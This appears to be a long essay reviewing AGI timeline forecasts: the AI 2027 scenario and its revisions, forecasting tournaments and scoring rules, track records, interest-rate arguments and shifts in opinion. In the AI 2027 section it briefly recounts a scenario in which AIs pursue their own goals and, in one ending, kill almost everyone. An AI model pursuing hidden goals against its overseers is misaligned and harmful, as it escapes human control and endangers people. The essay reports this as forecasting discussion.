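Stefan Schubert's essay addresses people who distrust vague hunches and long chains of reasoning and want clear empirical trends, an attitude he calls epistemic conservatism and partly shares. He thinks this attitude favoured long timelines five or ten years ago. Biological Anchors used real data but relied on a doubtful comparison between brains and computers. METR's graph needs fewer assumptions because it measures what AI does. Revenue needs fewer still, since people who pay for AI and use it every day are unlikely to be wrong about whether it is useful to them. AI revenue has grown so fast that very long timelines would require a dramatic slowdown, and Schubert says that anyone who predicts such a slowdown has the burden of proof.

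Schubert also has to explain why expert opinion doesn't offset the trends. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, economists expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, even if AI was outperforming top humans at research and doing nearly all physical tasks by 2030. Schubert suspects they hadn't thought much about that scenario, so he gives more weight to the trends. His suspicion is reasonable but convenient, since a sceptic could say the same about surveys that give early dates.

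Bouchard's main objection was that a trend with no causal explanation predicts nothing. An accelerating car will not exceed the speed of light, and The Economist once forecast a fourteen-bladed razor by extending the trend in blade counts. Investors can't forecast a share price by extending last year's trend either. Growing revenue is also compatible with AI that is useful and profitable but never becomes general.

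A trend can be useful for prediction before anyone can explain it. Sailors used tide tables long before Newton explained the tides. AI's abilities also have a causal explanation, which Cotra used: more computation and better algorithms produce more capable systems. Forecasters can use this explanation to estimate when the trend might slow. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland expects growth in computation to slow a lot in the 2030s, so if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it could take much longer.

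Bouchard's argument about revenue is stronger. A commenter who found the figures astonishing noted that Anthropic had tripled its revenue in one quarter, a rate of about 80-fold a year, but added that it would be stupid to extend this through December. Anyone who expects a trend to slow needs a basis for predicting when, and the chart doesn't provide one.

Schubert does establish something narrower. Sceptics could once simply dismiss early AGI as speculation, but now they have to predict that several measured trends will break or explain why those trends could continue without leading to AGI. Bouchard attempted such an explanation with the narrow-AI argument, and so in practice accepted part of this burden. Trends are not the only reason early AGI is taken more seriously. Williams (2026) wrote in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that it would be nice but wrong to dismiss talk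 of imminent superintelligence as the work of charlatans, and first cited the pioneers and successful forecasters who take it seriously.

### AI 2027

The most widely discussed early forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month from the middle of 2025. OpenBrain's AIs get steadily better at programming and begin to speed up AI research. In early 2027 they are close to automating coding, and China steals the leading model. Within about a year of automating coding, AI improves itself to superintelligence, which means it is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. When signs appear that the AI is pursuing its own goals, a committee has to decide whether to slow development. In one ending the committee carries on and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030, and in the other it slows down and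 humanity narrowly survives.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland did most of the work on AI 2027, with Romeo Dean part-time, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from over a hundred people. They also published two versions of a timelines model. One extended the trend in METR's time horizon until AI could replace the best programmers. The other started from AI's scores on a set of research tasks and added time for each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be missing something.

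The forecast date for AGI depended heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the one before. If every doubling takes five months, ten doublings take 50 months. If the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, ten take about 33 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The data can't yet distinguish these possibilities well, so people who agree about every past measurement can disagree by years about the date.

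A critic writing as titotal found several mistakes in the model. The authors corrected most of them and paid a $500 bounty, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. On AXRP, Lifland accepted some of titotal's technical points and rejected the claim that such modelling has little value. Corrections to the model were one reason he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July.

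*AI 2027* started partly from its answer, as its authors say openly. Cotra's forecast was suspected of the same thing. Kokotajlo already had a median of 2027 when they began writing in early 2024, and the timelines model came later. Lifland said on AXRP that the model was mainly an explanation of their reasoning, and that moving the story to 2028 would have taken a great deal of work. An argument that went into the model did move Kokotajlo's median to 2028 two months before publication, but the story kept its original year.

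### The year in the title

When AI 2027 was published, 2027 was only its authors' most likely single year for AGI. Lifland thinks the title led many people to focus on the date, more than the team had expected. He is glad that readers came away thinking AGI could arrive soon, but some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the median.

One critic, whom the team had consulted early in the project, later said that the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term attention, to the detriment of more cooperative people. One of the authors, who had preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like", replied that the team would probably have changed the title if the critic had objected before the launch. Another participant thought the authors' dates had been too early but told them not to worry much about the title. This person argued that nobody will mind the year if AI has obviously stopped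 being a normal technology by the end of 2027, and that if it hasn't, "AI 2029" would not have been a better title.

If AGI arrives in 2029, a later title would have looked prescient, while critics would have had two years to mock "AI 2027". In early 2026 Kokotajlo, one of its authors, gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so by his estimate the title would probably look wrong. Readers later urged the authors to rename the scenario so that people would notice their forecasts had changed. An author replied that this would be a very inefficient way to repeat something they had said from the start, and that they would rather publish more scenarios set in other years. But many people will only ever remember the title, even though a forecaster can revise a median quickly.

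### Later, then earlier

The authors have since revised their dates several times and changed which milestones they forecast. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AGI again means AI that matches top human experts. The dates below are medians unless the table gives a probability.

| Forecast made | Automating coding or research | AGI |
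|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland 2030, for a slightly stronger coder | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | Kokotajlo end of 2030, Lifland start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Both about 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | Slightly earlier than in April |
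| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

AI Futures Project's rebuilt model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Newspapers treated this as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The team complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new median, and had attributed Lifland's results to Kokotajlo. On a fair comparison, Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three years, and his most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029. The newspapers were still right that the forecasts had moved later, and the team admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently.

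METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplified the rebuilt model and used deliberately conservative assumptions. It still predicted that AI would do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032, which suggests that dates in the early 2030s don't depend on the original model's boldest features.

By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had revised their forecasts in the other direction in response to the evidence. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated time METR's horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time, this second change brings the date forward by about six months. It rests on an impression,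 whereas METR's data at least constrain the first change. The update also cited their estimate that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. A critic objected that this figure came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of how useful AI is in practice.

In August the team reduced its reliance on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would do. They preferred to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put it at 2, guessed that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

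5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The starting value is very uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, and METR thought this too low, while Anthropic's staff reported 4. Starting from 1.2 gives a wait of 33 months, and starting from 4 gives 13.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date, but he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker support than it sounds. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously confirming what they already believed. It says they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his. Choosing inputs without seeing the results is close to the precaution missing from the argument about Cotra, and more modellers should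 adopt it. The three authors still differed widely. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

### November 2026

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the authors now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, there will be an AI researcher in 2027 that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers. They published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and called for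 a pause.

Several well-known commentators moved their forecast dates earlier in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to tell them this, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the pace of their internal work for months. One answer is that METR has much less reason to exaggerate than the companies do.

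Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research at one company does not show whether an automated AI researcher would soon become expert at everything, which is the step most sceptics doubt. He also distrusts the reported uplift, which came from Slack polls where Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to report how much AI sped up their work, with answers as high as 12-fold. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was about 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold.

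The OpenAI survey deserves more weight than the Slack polls because respondents said what they would give up, which is harder to inflate than a multiple. It covered a different company, though, and compared current AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, while respondents to the Slack polls judged how the latest model affected their own work. The survey results make the highest figures hard to believe but don't show that Anthropic's acceleration is small.

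Tadepalli also calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". The suspicion now is that forecasters are rushing together towards early dates, whereas in 2020 it was that a forecaster had kept her date late enough to sound sensible. The new suspicion is as hard to test as the old one. *AI 2027* fits the new one poorly, however, because its authors spent most of 2025 moving their dates later, despite the year in its title.

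## Track records of forecasters, companies and markets

Arguments about why a forecaster changed a date tend to go unresolved because nobody can observe the motive. Old forecasts are easier to check. People still dispute whether AGI has arrived, but since 2022 forecasters have made many predictions about test scores, prizes and revenue, and a good number can now be checked. Someone who got these right seems to deserve more attention on AGI. How much more depends on how the forecasts are scored and on whether skill at predicting next year's test results carries over to AGI.

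### Scoring a probability

Someone who gives an event a 30% chance is neither right nor wrong when it happens. Forecasting researchers therefore turn each forecast into a penalty and average the penalties over many questions. The best-known penalty is the Brier score. If p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

(p − o)².

A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The logarithmic score uses only q, the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

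−ln(q).

This score is also 0 for a perfect forecast, but it has no upper limit. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.09 if she forecasts 10%, 0.10 if she forecasts 0%, and 0.13 if she forecasts 30%.

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities two groups gave this outcome in 2022.

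| Forecasters | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Someone guessing 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both groups did badly, though the experts did somewhat better. The scoring rules differ more in how they treat extreme confidence. A forecaster who had given AI one chance in a thousand would have a Brier score of 1.00, barely worse than the superforecasters', but a logarithmic score of 6.91. The logarithmic score suits AGI forecasts better, since a government might reasonably ignore a risk of 0.01% but prepare for one of 2%. However, it gives an infinite penalty for a single careless 0%, which outweighs years of good forecasts.

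One question proves little under either rule. Events with a 2.3% chance do happen, about once in every 43 tries.

### The 2022 tournament

Those probabilities come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

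Both groups had also underestimated how well language models would do on three tests, of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across these and the Olympiad, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together makes the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the experts' advantage, because it treats four closely related questions as independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was bound to do badly on all of them.

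The superforecasters were further off on training costs. They expected the most expensive training run to cost about $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. In 2023 Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so spending had passed the 2030 figure within a year of the forecast. Cotra's 2020 report had predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025. The superforecasters' error on costs matters more than an error on test scores, because models like Cotra's estimate the date of AGI partly from how much developers will spend.

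Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, because the experts' advantage on AI did not extend to other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. In both fields, people who worked on the technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Some of the AI experts' success may therefore come from ordinary enthusiasm for their own subject.

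Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, which is a reason to trust a group's forecast over that of its most impressive member.

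The institute had hoped to learn whose views about the long run deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A larger test comes in 2030, when one question will be settled by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Their logarithmic scores, where lower is better, will be 0.01 and 0.09 if he says no, a small difference, and 4.6 and 2.4 if he says yes.

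### LEAP

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey in which it regularly questions AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

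Some of these forecasts soon became outdated. On 20 April 2026 the panel began forecasting the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

LEAP's panelists rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, twice as large a change as the experts'. The superforecasters had made larger errors about AI than the experts, so they had more to correct, and their willingness to do so speaks well of them.

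The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast AGI later than the usual summary suggests. The institute asked them how likely AGI was before 2100 and, if it came, in which year. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Together, these imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a median arrival date in the late 2050s.

The question is also indirect, because it asks when most LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. This lets the institute settle the question even though the definition of AGI is disputed, but the answers are easy to misreport. Someone who is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose a given scenario should answer "25%", which doesn't mean the scenario has a 25% chance of happening. The institute corrected its post after readers noticed a mix-up over this kind of wording, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's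 *Introducing LEAP*.

### Metaculus

In 2020, the median forecast among Metaculus users put AGI about fifty years away. By December 2024, with more than a thousand forecasts, the median was 2031, and users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027.

Because the Metaculus question's definition of AGI is flawed, even a perfect forecast of its outcome could mislead a reader who wants to know how AI will affect work. Metaculus could announce AGI while machines still can't do most remote jobs, or withhold the announcement because a robot can't assemble a model car.

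The steady movement towards earlier dates also reflects slightly badly on the forecasters. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance today and expects to give it 40% next year should give it 40% now. One big surprise, such as ChatGPT, can move everyone's forecasts in the same direction without anyone having reasoned badly, but a shift that continues for years looks more like people repeatedly reacting too little to new evidence.

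In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated growth in computation and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Older AI forecasts have also held up better than their reputation suggests. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in Grace's 2016 survey and judged that, overall, the researchers surveyed had got the pace "just right". Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI forecasting, found that language models nonetheless surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

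### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. His results use annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
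| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

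Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders slightly overestimated it. He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as in its scenario.

He attributes his errors to two causes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and because he didn't know whether this would last, he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On the curve he describes, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly.

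Todd has a stake in the result. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, and in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype, and a finding that nearly everyone's forecasts were too low helps him answer them. He also chose which forecasts to include. But he reports his own misses in detail, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may prove too high, and most of the outcomes are public numbers that don't depend on his judgement.

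He also found no large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Someone who dismissed AI's test scores and predicted an ordinary economy would have been right about the economy but badly wrong about the scores.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have graded it a little more harshly than Todd did. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress at about 65% of the story's pace, meaning it takes about 18 months to cover what the story covers in a year. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, but they thought it fairer to average within each category first. By July, newer data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

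Even very good forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Ajeya Cotra came third among 421 entrants in a contest to predict AI's progress in 2025. She published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. By 5 March, her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative, as she admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

### Mathematics and the sceptics

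Hardly anyone foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median date of 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. The median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. An expert could have given that higher probability and still thought a solution in 2026 was almost impossible.

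Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". The forecast was right, although most published researchers had agreed with Marcus.

Marcus has done better on other questions. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would manage more than four of the tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, marks this correct and finds that AI could perhaps do one. It also marks several bold forecasts false, including Aidan McLau's 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. McLau missed by at least nine months, but his view of where mathematics was heading was still much more accurate than that of researchers who expected to wait until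 the 2050s.

Other sceptics have worse track records. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks the predictions of a widely cited critic of the industry against company accounts. In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu had earlier found that well-known futurists were mostly wrong too, so he seems unlikely to be biased towards the industry.

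### Missed deadlines

Company leaders look much worse on a scorecard that counts only hits and misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code within months and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

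Todd judges company leaders' predictions less harshly because he measures how late each event was. He estimates that things they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. If a chief executive predicts something for June and it happens the following March, Todd counts that as a small error, while it is listed as a failure in the ledger. The ledger also covers the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most. Todd's method is better for deciding when to prepare, and the ledger's is better for deciding whether to sign a contract with a deadline.

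Forecasters can keep an audience after being wrong. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that by the end of 2027 it would do anything digital at a superhuman level, and within days the post had 1.5 million views. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) complains that most of the media don't know how to handle such forecasts. On each occasion he offered to bet Musk a million dollars, which would have put a financial penalty on a wrong forecast, but he says that he got no reply.

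### From test scores to AGI

A good record of predicting AI test results supports a forecast of early AGI only if people who expect AGI later predicted different results. Suppose a listener considers two forecasters equally credible. One expects AGI by 2030 and gives an 80% chance of a high score on FrontierMath. The other expects AGI after 2045 but gives the high score a 60% chance, because she thinks such tests show little about real work. If an AI then gets the high score, the listener's confidence in the first forecaster should rise from 50% to 57% (0.8 / 1.4). If the second forecaster had based her late date on AI being bad at mathematics and given the high score only a 10% chance, the listener's confidence in the first should rise to 89% (0.8 / 0.9).

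Real disagreements often resemble the first case. Epoch AI analysed the contest in which Cotra came third and found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates for AGI differ widely, largely because they disagree about what test scores mean.

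The entrants predicted test scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were much worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Their skill at predicting test scores didn't extend even to the following year's revenue or public opinion, which are much more familiar subjects than AGI.

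Epoch also points out that tests of AI research ability tend to use tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. An AI could therefore pass the tests and still be unable to do the research. But a sceptic who repeatedly and wrongly predicts that AI will fail the next test should eventually revise the view behind those predictions.

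### Yudkowsky's record

People also use old predictions to argue about how much to trust a particular person. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, which badly frightened some readers. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that they should give his estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

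Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement finding deep insights and writing an AI that could improve itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data, which have since proved central.

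Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked", and later admitted that he had used the first ones that came to mind. He conceded that he hadn't properly weighed them against Yudkowsky's achievement in seeing the problem so early. But he stood by his claim that the examples showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He argued that someone may be the first to take an idea seriously because they are overconfident, so being early doesn't make them reliable about its probability.

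One researcher replied that people who break new ground will tend to have mixed records, while people with cleaner records have often made no large claims at all. On this view, Yudkowsky's judgement is most valuable for deciding which ideas deserve attention, and readers can correct for his overconfidence. Another researcher answered that exact probabilities matter to anyone with money to spend. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic helps humanity's long-term survival in only one future out of 10,000, compared with half of them if the chance is 50%.

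The second researcher's argument is stronger for Garfinkel's purpose, which was to consider how much weight to give a number. The first is right that simply counting errors favours people who say little. It would favour Yudkowsky himself on AGI dates, since he has mostly declined to give them. He did comparatively well when he put a probability on something checkable. He gave AI a 16% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and his logarithmic score of 1.83 was better than either group's in the 2022 tournament. But that forecast and the nanotechnology forecast each covered only one question, and neither is much evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

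### What interest rates would show

Investors stand to lose money if their expectations are wrong, so their behaviour might reveal more than a survey answer. Early in 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued from this that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI within about thirty years. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon, or to be dead. If enough investors expected either, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation), but long-term real rates were low.

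The argument rests on a standard equation in economics:

r = ρ + θg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of their consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and consumption growth of 2% a year, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected consumption growth of 30% a year, it would be 31%. Share prices are harder to interpret, because AGI would raise future profits but the higher interest rate would make those profits worth less today.

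AGI would be much less visible in market prices if investors thought it was only a possibility. One example is a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years, in a scenario where AGI arrives after ten years and raises growth from 2% to 10% for the other twenty.

| Investors' chance of AGI | Yearly interest on the bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 20% chance of explosive growth from AGI would raise interest rates by only about half a percentage point. Bondholders would be so rich in a future with AGI that a bond's payment would be worth a fifth as much to them as in a future without it, so the bond's price mostly reflects the future without AGI. Government borrowing or worries about inflation can easily move rates by half a point. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors weren't confident of explosive growth, but only weak evidence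 that they thought it impossible.

Investors may also expect AGI without expecting explosive growth. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast growth of only 3.5% a year even if AI outperformed the best human researchers. With that growth rate, the equation gives an interest rate of 4.5%. The equation also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. But a worker who expects AI to take her job and enrich shareholders has a reason to save more, which pushes rates down.

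A trader who thinks the market is wrong can't necessarily correct it. To profit from rising rates, she has to bet against long-term bonds, and she may lose money for years while she waits. She gains nothing if AI kills everyone. She does best if other investors soon adopt her view, so she has to forecast both AI progress and their opinions.

A participant in a later discussion of Open Philanthropy's forecasts said that the organization's advisers had earned unusually high returns by betting that AI would progress faster than investors expected. That suggests prices were slow to reflect the evidence, though people whose bets failed are less likely to be mentioned in such discussions.

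## Events and endorsements that shifted opinion from 2022 to 2026

Most people hear about AGI when a company releases an impressive system or a famous scientist says he is worried, rather than by following scored forecasts or bond prices. A new system is evidence about AI, while a scientist's statement is mainly evidence about what well-informed people think. Between 2022 and 2026 the two often came within weeks of each other, so working out which one changed people's minds takes some care.

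### ChatGPT and Hinton's resignation

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Specialists learned little from it about what AI could do, because OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early that year and developers could already pay to use similar ones. Ajeya Cotra had moved her median forecast from about 2052 to 2040 before ChatGPT came out. People who followed the field saw GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the bigger technical step.

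For most other people, ChatGPT was new evidence that they could examine themselves. Someone trying to convince a sceptical colleague that AI was moving fast no longer had to describe a research paper, because the colleague had probably tried ChatGPT and knew that many others had too.

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on neural networks. He said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, with low confidence. He repeated it in 2024 and 2025, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

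Hinton offered a judgement about what GPT-4 meant, but no new experiment, and anyone willing to pay for a subscription could try the model. Listeners had unusual reasons to trust his judgement. He was reversing a long-held opinion and had just left a company that stood to gain from hype, although at 75 he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. Listeners can discount a chief executive's forecast because he would make it whether or not it was true, but that objection hardly applies to Hinton.

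AI Impacts' median forecast for machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between its 2022 and October 2023 surveys. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Hinton's resignation and a famous public statement all came in that interval, so the surveys can't separate Hinton's influence from that of the new AI systems.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence, 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no evidence. Its signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

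A signed public statement works by creating common knowledge. Suppose half the members of a university department privately think AI could be catastrophic, and each expects colleagues to find the idea silly. A private conversation may reveal one ally. A worried lecturer can learn from an anonymous survey that many researchers agree with her, but not which ones, and she doesn't know whether her head of department has read it. When newspapers report a list of signatures, she learns the names and can assume that her head of department has seen them too and assumes the same about her. She and any colleague tempted to call her a crank then both know that the charge would also apply to signatories such as Hinton.

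Organisers also make signing easier by collecting signatures privately and publishing them together, so nobody has to go first in public. If a professor would sign only alongside fifty others, the organisers can wait until they have fifty and then ask him. This gets around the problem in Granovetter's threshold model, where people stay silent because too few others have acted before them. The May statement's wording also helped, because it asked for nothing as specific as the open letter published two months earlier, which had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. People who shared that letter's worry but disliked its remedy had a reason not to sign it.

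The statement was also vague because it gave no date, so a researcher whose median forecast for AGI was 2070 could have sincerely signed it. It made fear of AI respectable, but it helped near-term forecasts only indirectly, by making the whole subject harder to ridicule. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, so the list of signatories also made it common knowledge that the field's most honoured researchers disagreed.

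### "Situational Awareness" and the company leaders

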